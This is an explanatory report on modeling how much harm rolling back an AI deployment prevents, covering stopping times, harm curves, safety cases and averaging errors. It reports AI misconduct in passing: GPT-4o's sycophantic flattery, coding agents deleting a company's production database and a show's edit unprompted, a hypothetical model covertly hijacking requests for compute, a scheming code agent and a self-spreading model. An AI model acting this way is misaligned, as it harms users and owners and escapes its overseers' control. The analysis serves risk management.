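# How much harm AI rollback prevents: modeling harm against detection and withdrawal time

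## What rollback credit is and how it is calculated

AI rollback means undoing a deployment after release by restricting access to the model, withdrawing it, or restoring an earlier version. This is easiest with a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls and which users reach over the internet, because the developer can change what every user gets without touching anyone's machine.

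Rollback credit is the share of expected harm that a risk estimate subtracts because the developer can roll the system back. Testing before release does not catch everything, so a developer who can withdraw a harmful model quickly arguably runs a smaller risk than one who cannot.

### A rollback on a timeline

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to soften the behavior. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which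 took about 24 hours.

| Moment | What happened | Date in 2025 | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The update starts to reach users | Thursday, April 24 | 0 |
| Alert | Staff see that the behavior is wrong | By Sunday, April 27 | About 3 |
| Decision | Staff start the full rollback | Monday, April 28 | About 4 |
| Withdrawal | The previous version is back everywhere | About Tuesday, April 29 | About 5 |

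Onset is when a deployed system starts to cause or enable the harm in question. The detection delay, D, is the time from onset to the first alert that reaches a person or system able to act, which was about three days in this case. The decision time, C, runs from that alert to the instruction to stop, and the withdrawal time, W, runs from that instruction until the system can no longer add to the harm. C and W were each about a day, so the total stopping time, S = D + C + W, was about five days.

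The split between D and C is a rougher estimate than the total. Staff were sure on Sunday, but one of them may well have received a convincing complaint on Saturday. If so, D was shorter and C longer by the same amount, and S is unchanged. Some expert testers had remarked before the launch that the model felt slightly off. Those remarks came before onset, so they are evidence of a fault in the review that approved the update and don't affect the detection delay.

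Detection time and withdrawal time are worth separating because a developer may have measured only one of them. In November 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) described Control Room, a system OpenAI can use to halt jobs across its research infrastructure. A job's output ends at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop it. This is a withdrawal time for research jobs, and it doesn't include how long a problem runs before someone gives the instruction.

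OpenAI had published targets for the earlier steps that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The three figures add up to about an hour, but that hour starts when the monitoring surfaces the activity, which may be long after onset. If a monitor misses a problem for a week, D is a week and half an hour.

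Detection alone earns no credit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, and that its effect on risk depends on whether its signals reliably trigger a timely response, such as human review, an access restriction or a rollback.

### Corrections short of shutdown, and the safety case

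The early framework for such responses comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*. They sort a developer's options into five classes:

- restrictions on users, by blocking some or by keeping only an approved list;
- limits on how often people or applications can call the model;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or switching off users' ability to retrain the model;
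- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, from removal from the market to destruction of the model.

Developers can combine these tools. O'Brien and his co-authors want the range to be wide because shutting down a model breaks whatever customers have built on it, and a developer with no milder option may hesitate. That hesitation counts as decision time, so having more tools can shorten S even when no single tool is fast.

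Milder corrections can leave some of the harm in place, as one of their invented incidents shows. A model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off nearly all users within hours, but essential customers on an approved list keep their access, and about 15% of their requests still produce unrelated answers. The harm stops only when the security team shuts down the whole model, so W has to run until then. A developer who ended W at the automatic limit would claim too much credit, though a careful estimate would account for how much the limit slowed the harm.

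All of this presupposes control over access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights are public, since the restrictions are largely unenforceable once anyone can run a copy. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training; whoever has them has the model.)

A developer who relies on corrections has to argue that they are enough, and developers increasingly make this argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which begins with "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to show that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and AI developers have now adopted it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes for its frontier models. Ziosi and her co-authors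 are less sure that the method suits such an unsettled technology. A safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, and they worry that it may create a false sense of safety.

A safety case often relies on a risk estimate, which combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. Here, the estimate is an expected harm, and the developer argues that it stays below some threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full argument of this kind for a hypothetical AI assistant. One claim the conclusion depends on is that the developer will correct the deployment within one month of identifying that risk is rising toward the threshold. The one-month figure is a placeholder, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

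*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that proposes limiting further harm by returning to a previous version or, as a last resort, fully removing the model from the market. The reviewers gave the policy 25%, partly because the developer had not specified what would trigger either a pause or a removal. Without a trigger, we cannot estimate C, which we need to estimate S.

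### Why committed harm is the quantity to count

Suppose a model gives a user workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The developer finds out and withdraws the model a week later, and the user releases the pathogen six months after that. The rollback does nothing to prevent the outbreak. But nobody has fallen ill by the day of the withdrawal, so anyone counting only the harm felt by then would get zero and conclude that the rollback came in time.

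The calculation should count committed harm, which is harm that will occur even if the developer withdraws the system now, whether or not anyone has felt it yet. The outbreak is therefore counted on the day the user gets the instructions. O'Brien and colleagues likewise reason that the potential damage from dangerous text is done once it reaches the user, and they treat the theft of a model's weights as similarly irreversible. A stolen copy keeps running even if the developer switches off its own servers.

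In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) built a trial safety case for a fictional robot maker that lets an AI agent write product code. The case includes a promise to suspend the agent if it turns out to be scheming, that is, covertly working against the people it serves. They point out that suspension stops the agent from writing more code but does nothing about code already inside robots that customers have bought. They therefore treat take-down as necessary but not sufficient, and count the risk it leaves as residual risk.

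In the same safety case, take-down includes a quarantine, in which the company traces everything the agent has contributed since the last clean version and pulls it from every build. Much of the harm from code that the company has accepted but not yet shipped is therefore still avoidable, so it is not yet committed. Without the quarantine, that code would go out to customers even after the agent had stopped. The amount of harm committed on a given day thus depends on what "withdrawal" includes, so a developer has to define withdrawal before estimating harm.

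*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested recovery procedure, which may need compensating transactions if an agent has written to external systems. It also recommends identifying irreversible side effects before enabling a change and putting stricter controls on them.

Rollback can still receive credit when harm is irreversible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes, among its criteria for tracking a dangerous capability, that the risk be "instantaneous or irremediable". Instantaneous harm leaves no time for rollback. But when irremediable harm accumulates gradually, an early rollback can prevent most of the harm still to come, even though it cannot repair what has already happened.

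### The formula

Write H(t) for the committed harm t days after onset if nobody intervenes. This is the harm curve. It never falls, since harm already committed stays committed. Write L for the horizon, the time at which the harm would have ended, or the estimate stops counting, without a rollback. Then

credit = 1 − E[H(min(S, L))] / E[H(L)]

The denominator is the expected harm without rollback, and the numerator is the expected harm despite rollback, known as residual harm. The formula uses min(S, L), the smaller of S and L, because a stop after the horizon prevents nothing. In that case, the numerator equals the denominator and the credit is zero.

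E stands for expected value. Nobody knows in advance how fast harm will build up or how long the response will take, so the estimator multiplies the harm in each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The chance that the harm ever starts multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and credit depends only on what happens after the harm starts. The remaining risk is the original estimate multiplied by one minus the credit.

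In the simplest case, harm accrues evenly over 90 days and would then end even without a rollback, so L is 90. The alert comes after seven days, the decision takes one more day and the withdrawal another, so the system stops on day 9 and S is 9. Everything is known for certain, so the formula doesn't need the expectation signs. Harm is proportional to time, so H(9) is a tenth of H(90), and the credit is 1 − 9/90, or 90%.

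In this example, each day saved through better monitoring or a faster off switch raises the credit by a little over one percentage point. Most of the room for improvement is in detection, which takes seven of the nine days. If harm accumulated in a different pattern, the same nine days would give a different credit. Averaging causes separate problems when S and H vary between incidents.

The choice of horizon can also make the credit misleading. If the estimator assumes that the harm would have continued at the same rate for much longer than 90 days, the credit rises, even though the developer responds no faster and the victims of the first nine days are no better off. A high credit may therefore reflect a long horizon rather than a quick response. And because credit is a share of the expected harm, a 90% reduction can still leave an unacceptable amount of harm when the expected harm is very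 large.

### Rollback and blocking

Rollback acts after onset, while other safeguards block an action before it takes effect, so a risk estimate has to treat them differently. For example, a filter that stops a dangerous answer from reaching the user makes onset less likely or lowers the harm curve. Rollback leaves the curve unchanged until S and cuts it off there.

The same tool can be a deployment correction or a blocking safeguard, depending on when the developer adds it. Output filtering is listed above as a correction, and it is one if the developer adds it in response to an incident. A filter in place from the first day is a blocking safeguard, so its effect belongs in E[H(L)], before any credit is subtracted. Counting it again as part of the rollback would subtract the same protection twice.

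When harm is committed quickly, most of the prevention has to come from blocking. Barrett and colleagues reach this conclusion for their robot maker because dangerous code could enter a product before anyone suspends the agent. They put the main check before new code joins the product, so the code waits for the review. A slow review then delays the company but does not add to the harm. They keep the take-down for problems the review misses, because some become visible only in the agent's whole history of contributions.

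A developer needs evidence for the inputs to justify a figure like 90%, because the formula returns a respectable percentage whatever they are. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 rollback gives the stopping time S to within about a day, which is more than many developers could offer. But it includes no measure of the harm done per day and no estimate of how long the harm would have lasted had the update stayed in place. Even for this well-documented rollback, nobody outside the company can calculate the credit from what it published. A developer who claims credit before release has to supply the harm curve and the horizon, and also has to forecast the stopping time.

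## How different kinds of harm build up over time

The 90% in the example above depends on harm accruing evenly. If harm builds up differently, the share prevented by the same nine-day stop over the same 90-day horizon can be close to 100% or close to zero.

### Steady, growing and front-loaded harm

Steady harm, as in that example, is a reasonable first guess for a hosted model with a stable number of users, a fixed fraction of whom misuse it. The curve is H(t) = rt, where r is the harm per day, and r cancels:

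credit = 1 − rS/rL = 1 − S/L

Few published figures could be used to set r, but Anthropic has released one that comes close. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 distinct research efforts that raised concern. That is a little over one a day if every effort began within the 30 days, which is doubtful because some such projects run for weeks. A single count also can't show whether the rate holds from month to month. Anthropic could not be certain that the researchers intended harm, so this is a rate of worrying use, which a modeler would still have to convert into a rate of harm.

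Some harms feed on themselves. Suppose the harm added each day doubles every ten days, so that the total follows H(t) = 2^(t/10) − 1, in units of the harm done in the first ten days. The total is 1 by day 10, 3 by day 20, 7 by day 30 and 511 by day 90. By day 9 it is about 0.87, so

credit = 1 − (2^0.9 − 1)/(2^9 − 1) = 1 − 0.87/511 = 99.8%

The figure is so high because most of the harm would have come at the end. The last ten days alone account for 256 of the 511 units, so a developer who waited until day 80 to withdraw the system could still claim to have prevented 50% of the harm. Faster growth raises the percentage further. If total harm after t days were 2^t − 1, roughly doubling every day, withdrawal after nine days would let through 511 units instead of 0.87. The share prevented would still round to 100%, because the harm assumed to follow would increase even more.

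Two examples suggest how such a curve could arise, but neither justifies 90 days of doubling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a loop in which a communications failure hinders the emergency response, and the slow repairs then prolong the communications failure. The paper also notes that feedback can dampen a disruption or stay within bounds. O'Brien and colleagues give a faster example in their invented incident, where a model hijacks other users' requests and the share of unrelated answers rises from about 15% to about 30% in an hour. That share cannot double twice more, because it would exceed 100%.

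There is evidence that harm can spread, but it doesn't include a doubling time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

Front-loaded harm runs the other way. Suppose half of the remaining harm becomes committed every two days. As a share of the eventual total, H(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/2). By day 90 practically all of it is in, so

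credit = 1 − (1 − 2^(−4.5))/(1 − 2^(−45)) ≈ 2^(−4.5) = 4.4%

The share of harm that can still be prevented halves every two days, so after nine days, or four and a half halvings, 4.4% is left. To prevent 50% of the harm, the developer would have to stop the system within two days, and to prevent 90%, within about seven hours.

Harm from data theft builds up in roughly this way, but it can do so much faster. In one breach that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. If the share of harm that could still be prevented halved every three hours, stopping the attack one hour after onset would prevent 79% of the harm, stopping it after twelve hours would prevent 6%, and stopping it on day 9 would prevent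 almost none.

Software can fail just as abruptly without an attacker. In 2012, a glitch in trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite this case, doubt that people can respond to such failures fast enough unless some of the response is automatic.

### How the horizon changes the credit

The table gives the general formula for each curve and the credit for a nine-day stop under two horizons. In the formulas, d is the doubling time (ten days here) and h is the halving time (two days).

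| Pattern of harm | H(t) | Credit | L = 90 days | L = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | rt | 1 − S/L | 90% | 70% |
| Growing | 2^(t/d) − 1 | 1 − (2^(S/d) − 1)/(2^(L/d) − 1) | 99.8% | 88% |
| Front-loaded | 1 − 2^(−t/h) | 1 − (1 − 2^(−S/h))/(1 − 2^(−L/h)) | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The horizon hardly matters for front-loaded harm, because nearly all of it has happened by day 30. For steady harm, the longer horizon raises the credit by 20 points, and an estimator who assumed that the harm would have run for a whole year could claim 97.5%.

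A long horizon doesn't distort the result if the original estimate and the credit both use it. For example, steady harm of one unit a day comes to 365 units over a year, and a credit of 97.5% correctly leaves about nine. But suppose the developer estimates the risk over 30 days, which gives 30 units, and then applies the 90% credit for a 90-day horizon. The remaining risk comes out at three units, a third of the true figure. A reviewer can catch this mismatch by asking for the residual harm, H(S), in units rather than as a percentage and checking that it equals the original estimate times one minus the credit.

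The right value of L is hard to establish, even for an honest estimator, because once a rollback stops the harm, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted. In one of the Anthropic cases, an attacker stole a key that gave access to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case it describes, so the three weeks may only be the time it took to stop this campaign, rather than how long it would have lasted otherwise.

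An estimator can at least look for things that would end the harm without a rollback. The developer may plan to replace the model next month, or the harm may run out of victims. If growing harm would run out of victims by day 30, the horizon is 30 days and the credit is 88%, even if the model would have stayed on the market longer. When there is little evidence, a short horizon is the cautious choice, because under the steady and growing curves it can only lower the credit.

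### A single catastrophic event

Some harms would arrive all at once. The curve then stays at zero until some time T, when the event happens, and jumps to its full height. Rollback prevents either all of the harm or none of it, so the credit is the probability that stopping comes first:

credit = P(S before T) = ∫ f_T(t) P(S ≤ t) dt

Here f_T(t) is the probability density of the event at time t. The integral averages the chance that the developer has stopped the system by time t over all the times the event could happen, weighted by f_T(t). This version assumes that the event would eventually happen without a rollback, and that its timing is independent of how fast the developer responds.

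The answer is simple when both times are exponential, which means that the chance of the event (or of the stop) in the next hour is always the same, provided it hasn't happened yet. Write a for the rate of stopping and b for the rate of the event, each being one divided by the mean time. Then

credit = ∫ b·e^(−bt) (1 − e^(−at)) dt = a/(a + b) = mean of T / (mean of T + mean of S)

If stopping takes 3 days on average and the event takes 30 days on average to occur, the credit is 30/33, or 10/11. If the event's average falls to 1 day, the credit drops to 1/4. Even 1/4 is generous, because it depends on the exponentially distributed stopping time sometimes being very short. With the same 1-day average, a developer who always took exactly 3 days would stop before the event only 5% of the time.

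With a 90-day horizon, the developer who always stops on day 9 gets credit for the share of events within the horizon that would have come after day 9. If the event takes 30 days on average to occur, it has a 26% chance of occurring in the first nine days and a 95% chance of occurring within 90. The credit is 1 − 0.26/0.95, or about 73%.

These figures hold only if something other than the event can raise the alarm. If the event is the first alarm, S always comes after T, so the credit for that event is zero, whatever the averages are. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the company's cloud host. To prevent this, an alert would have had to come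 before the request, but there was little for anyone to notice beforehand because the agent had decided by itself to fix a login problem by deleting things.

Credit can still apply to later events of the same kind. O'Brien and colleagues mention an accident in which a malfunctioning Tesla driver-assistance system killed the driver. Suppose a fault like that would cause a fatal crash every ten days on average, or nine in 90 days. The first crash alerts the developer, who needs nine more days to withdraw the software. On average, 0.9 further crashes happen in that time, making a total of 1.9 instead of nine. The credit over the whole series is therefore 79%, although it is zero for the first crash.

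### Harm committed early and felt late

The curves so far all count committed harm. People who look back at an incident usually have only the visible damage to go by, which can make a rollback appear to have prevented much more harm than it did. Suppose that damage in the front-loaded case takes a week to show. The damage visible at withdrawal on day 9 is then only what was already unavoidable on day 2, which is half of the total. Someone estimating from that damage would credit the rollback with preventing 50% of the harm, when the true figure is 4.4%. If damage took nine days or longer to show, none would be visible at withdrawal and the estimate would be 100%.

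Misuse of knowledge is the clearest case of harm building up over time. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. The work involved genetic approaches linked to airborne transmission and adaptation to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts in its biological cases, but researchers keep what they learned before a ban.

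CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying it could not show that anyone would ever use the capability for weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and the case doesn't establish that any harm was on its way. The committed harm from such a case is therefore a small or unknown probability multiplied by a very large loss. An estimator can't set it to zero or assume an outbreak.

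The harm curve for knowledge also depends on the order in which the useful help arrives. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of effort by a novice, so a developer who stops the model on day 9 would interrupt an attempt that began at onset. The stop prevents the whole harm if the novice still lacks an essential step and can't find it anywhere else, but it prevents very little if the model explained the hard parts in the first week and only routine work remains. An estimator couldn't distinguish these cases by the number of messages exchanged.

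Harm from stolen data follows a similar pattern. The criminals in one of the Anthropic cases took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They then posted the data on a public website to press for a ransom. Cutting off their access to Claude does not recover the data, and fraud can continue as long as the identifiers and card numbers remain valid.

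### Copies and substitutes

Each escaped copy of a model's weights is itself a working model. Many developers release weights on purpose, as open-weight models that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such releases as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds no way to roll back all existing copies.

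According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host of a model can monitor use, limit or revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model, but it loses these powers over downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can remove its safety mechanisms or build it into an agent without the developer knowing. For harm done through such copies, the withdrawal time W is longer than any plausible horizon, so S is greater than L and the credit is zero.

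The developer can still take down the official download and publish a corrected version. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the developer can't guarantee that users will adopt the update, and people who mean harm have the least reason to. Removing the official download may not stop new copies either, because anyone who has the weights can redistribute them, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes.

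O'Brien and colleagues make a better argument for some credit. They point out that most large-scale AI deployments run on computers owned by a few cloud providers, so a provider could find a harmful deployment and shut it down even if the model is open. That would help with harms that need a great deal of computing, if the providers had agreed to act and could recognize the model. It would not stop a copy running on a private machine.

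The 99.8% for growing harm also holds only while the growth runs through systems that somebody can switch off. O'Brien and colleagues raise the hypothetical case of a model that spreads like a computer worm, sending copies of itself to other machines. The developer would probably have no control over those copies, so any harm they went on to do would count as committed harm from the day they escaped, even if little damage was visible that day.

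Withdrawal can also fail because users go elsewhere. In one case Singh describes, an operator reached Claude through an intermediary platform, which passed any request that Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator came back under new identities. If a rollback seems to prevent 90% of the harm but half of that harm moves to another model, the rollback really prevents 45%.

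O'Brien and colleagues expected this problem to grow as open models caught up, and some evidence suggests it has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, tested before its August 2025 release, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Judging by that test alone, a user cut off from the closed model would have lost little by switching to the open one. A developer who claims credit for withdrawing a model should therefore say what its users could switch to.

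### Harm that can be repaired

Repair can reduce the harm from an incident after it happens. When an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the founder at first had only a three-month-old backup, and he spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Jacobs, writing at that stage, described the data from the months since the backup as permanently lost. The cloud host, Railway, later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports on Railway's blog that the customer got all of its data back. The recovery did not undo the disruption that had already occurred. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

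Suppose that a share q of the harm done before the stop can be repaired afterwards. If the repair is possible only because the developer stopped in time, then

credit = 1 − (1 − q)·H(S)/H(L)

When q is one half, the credit in the front-loaded case rises from 4.4% to 52%. But if the same repair would have been possible without the rollback, it reduces the harm in both the numerator and the denominator, and the credit stays at 4.4%. The benefit of a good backup should therefore be counted in the original estimate, as should the benefit of a filter in place from the first day.

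Some repairs have a deadline. Railway's dashboard already allowed customers to undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent had used an older route on which deletions took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to that route. An undo window of u days works just like stopping u days sooner, because everything from the last u days is still reversible:

credit = 1 − H(S − u)/H(L)

For front-loaded harm with a nine-day stop, a two-day window doubles the credit from 4.4% to 8.8%, which is still poor. The window is much more useful for an obvious failure, such as a missing database, because the victim will notice well within 48 hours. If an agent were quietly corrupting a few records a day, most of the damage would fall outside the window before anyone looked.

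PocketOS was lucky, so it would be unwise to assume a high q from its case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and erased months of work. The two agents did much the same thing, but only PocketOS got its files back.

### Withdrawals that do harm

Stopping a system can hurt people who rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown in certain industries could cause deaths or serious economic damage. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organization can keep the legal right and the technical means to switch a system off but still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

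Write K for the harm that the withdrawal itself does. Then

net credit = 1 − (H(S) + K)/H(L)

If a system causes one unit of harm a day for 90 days and K is 20 units, stopping it after nine days leaves nine units of harm and adds 20, so the net credit is 68% instead of 90%. If most of the 90 units occur early, the same stop might prevent only four units while still adding 20. In that case, the developer would do better to leave the system running or find a narrower correction, and shouldn't claim credit for a shutdown it would have good reason not to carry out.

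K is likely to grow with time. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many other products had come to depend on either. Hospitals and power companies that have used a model for two years are likely to depend on it much more. Fallback systems lower K, and the developer can require customers to keep them.

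False alarms also reduce the net credit, because a withdrawal causes about as much loss when there was nothing to stop. If the developer in the steady example makes three mistaken withdrawals for every real problem, the total loss from withdrawals is 80 units and the net credit falls to about 1%.

It may be unclear even afterwards whether an alarm was false. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its Fable 5 model from everyone who was not a US citizen. Officials believed that users had partly broken through the model's safeguards, which the company denied. Cowen writes in *A Dangerous Turn in AI Regulation* that the only practical way to comply was to take the model down for everybody. Cowen sits on an Anthropic advisory board and opposed the order, but the loss he points to doesn't depend on which side was right, because American users lost the model even though the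 order did not cover them. If the officials were right, that loss is part of K and has to be weighed against the harm that the withdrawal prevented, but if Anthropic was right, the withdrawal prevented no such harm.

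## Why average figures can overstate what rollback prevents

A developer who has to justify a rollback credit will often summarize past incidents and drills as an average credit or an average stopping time. These averages can be wrong in several ways, most of which tend to overstate the harm that rollback prevents, though some can understate it.

### Averaging over incidents

Suppose a developer reviews 100 incidents. Ninety-five were slow and small. Each of these would have done one unit of harm without a rollback, and the rollback prevented 95% of it. The other five were fast and would have done 100 units each, of which rollback prevented only 5%. The average share of harm prevented per incident is (95 × 95% + 5 × 5%)/100, or 90.5%.

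| Incidents | Number | Harm without rollback | Credit | Harm prevented | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and small | 95 | 95 | 95% | 90.25 | 4.75 |
| Fast and large | 5 | 500 | 5% | 25 | 475 |
| All | 100 | 595 | 19.4% | 115.25 | 479.75 |

Harm-weighted credit averages over units of harm rather than over incidents. Rollback prevented 115.25 of the 595 units, so the harm-weighted credit is 19.4%. A developer who applied the per-incident average of 90.5% to the 595 units would expect about 57 units of residual harm. The actual residual harm is about 480 units, roughly 8.5 times as much.

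The credit formula given earlier is already harm-weighted, because it divides expected residual harm by expected total harm. The mistake is to work out a percentage for each incident and then average the percentages, which gives a rude chatbot reply the same weight as a stolen database. The two averages differ by a covariance term:

harm-weighted credit = average credit + Cov(X, c)/E[X]

Here X is the harm an incident would do without a rollback, and c is its credit. The covariance is negative when larger incidents have lower credit. In the example, the last term is −4.23/5.95, which takes 71 percentage points off the average. If size and credit were unrelated, the term would be zero and the simple average would be correct. If the large incidents were the slow ones, the average would be too low. For example, swapping the two credits in the table gives an average of 9.5% and a harm-weighted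 credit of 80.6%.

Average figures can overstate or understate what rollback prevents, depending on whether faster harms tend to be more severe. Some of the cases described above suggest that they are, but they are too few to establish a pattern. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, while the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did its harm one conversation at a time over several days. Verica, which compiled a public database of software incident reports, found no correlation between how long incidents lasted and how severe they were. That is evidence against a general rule, but it isn't conclusive for rollback. An incident can be long because the harm was slow or because the response was, and only slow harm suggests a high credit for rollback.

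A developer could check the relationship in its own records, but the result may depend on a few incidents. Someone who reviewed 20 of the 100 incidents above at random would miss all five large ones about a third of the time, and in those cases would report a credit of 95%.

Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, describes the same problem with web service outages. Suppose half of a service's outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts more than ten hours. Brooker fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, and the mean outage is then just over an hour. But customers are more likely to encounter a long outage than a short one, so the outages they encounter last about six hours on average. Because customers arrive partway through, Brooker's formula gives an average remaining wait of about three hours. With these figures,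 the longest tenth of outages account for half of all downtime, and would also account for half of the harm if harm accrued steadily during an outage.

### Putting the average stopping time into the harm curve

An estimate can also be wrong when there is only one kind of incident. Suppose the developer stops the system after one day in nine cases out of ten but takes 41 days in the tenth, perhaps because the alert went to someone who had left the company. The mean stopping time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5 days. The correct way to calculate the expected residual harm is to work out the harm for each stopping time and then average. The table compares this with the shortcut of reading the harm at day 5 off the curve, using a 42-day horizon.

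| Pattern of harm | H(t) | Harm at the mean, H(5) | Expected harm, E[H(S)] | Credit using the mean | Correct credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | t | 5 | 5 | 88% | 88% |
| Growing | 2^(t/7) − 1 | 0.64 | 5.79 | 99% | 91% |
| Front-loaded | 1 − 2^(−t/2) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 18% | 64% |

For growing harm, using the mean stop time of five days understates the residual harm by a factor of nine. Almost all of the 5.79 units of residual harm come from the one stop in ten that takes 41 days, by which time the harm has doubled nearly six times. For front-loaded harm, using the mean overstates the residual harm, because the usual one-day stop prevents 71% of the harm and a stop at five days would prevent much less. The rare long delay matters little here, since almost all the harm has already happened by day 20.

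The general result is Jensen's inequality. If a curve is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as it goes, then

E[H(S)] ≥ H(E[S])

and if it is concave, meaning that it flattens out, the inequality is reversed. To see why, draw a straight line between the points on the curve at day 1 and day 41. The expected harm is the height of that line at day 5. A convex curve sags below the line, so H(5) is too low, while a concave curve bulges above it, so H(5) is too high. When harm is steady, the curve is the line and the mean gives the right answer.

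Using the mean stopping time overstates credit for harm that accelerates and understates it for harm that tails off. Many harms probably do both, accelerating at first and then slowing as fewer potential victims remain, so the direction of the error depends on where the stopping times fall. The horizon, L, can also cause an error, even when harm is steady. If L were 30 days rather than 42, the 41-day stop would count as 30 days. Steady harm would then have an expected residual of 3.9 units rather than 5, and the correct credit would be 87%, while the mean would give 83%.

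How large is the gap? A common approximation is

E[H(S)] ≈ H(m) + ½·H″(m)·Var(S)

where m is the mean stopping time and H″ measures how sharply the curve bends there. It works when stopping times cluster around the mean. In the growing example they don't. The variance is 144, the approximation gives 1.8 units, and the true figure is more than three times that.

Uncertainty about how fast the harm grows has the same effect as variation in the response. Suppose the developer always stops on day 30, but the harm is equally likely to double every five days or every fifteen. The residual harm is either 63 units or 3, with an average of 33. Using the average doubling time of ten days would give an estimate of only 7.

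Estimators can correct this by using the whole range of values in the calculation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do this for AI-enabled cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each parameter, fit a distribution to the answers, and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values and calculates the harm for each draw. An estimator could treat S and the doubling time in the same way, provided the draws reflect any correlation between them. If the fastest-growing harms are also the hardest to notice, drawing the two values independently would again overstate the harm that rollback prevents.

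### How much a mean recovery time can show

Jensen's inequality is a problem even when the developer knows the mean stopping time exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from past incidents, which is hard. The closest measure in ordinary engineering is mean time to recovery (MTTR), which software companies have long tracked. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, Davidovič tested whether MTTR can detect a real improvement and concluded that such statistics are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis."

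Davidovič ran a simulation using incident records from three companies. Each run took two samples of incidents, shortened every incident in one of them by 10%, and compared the mean recovery times. Arnott reports in *What are MTTx Metrics Good For?* that the shortened sample still had the longer mean in 38% of the runs for Company A, 40% for Company B and 20% for Company C. The share was probably lower for Company C because it had more data. Slides published by USENIX list 609 incidents for Company C in 2019, compared with 173 for Company A and 103 for Company B.

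Recovery times are skewed. Most incidents end quickly but a few last very long, so the mean varies widely depending on which sample includes the long ones. According to InfoQ, 53% of the incidents in Verica's database ended within two hours. At Company B, the median was 67 minutes, but one incident in twenty lasted longer than 528 minutes.

*Measuring Incident Duration* accepts that the mean is misleading but argues against giving up on durations. It repeats the exercise with simulated incidents resembling Company B's, using the geometric mean, which is less affected by very long incidents. With 100 incidents in each group, the test detected a 50% improvement in 98% of runs but a 10% improvement in only 8%. Detecting the 10% improvement reliably took 4,000 incidents in each group.

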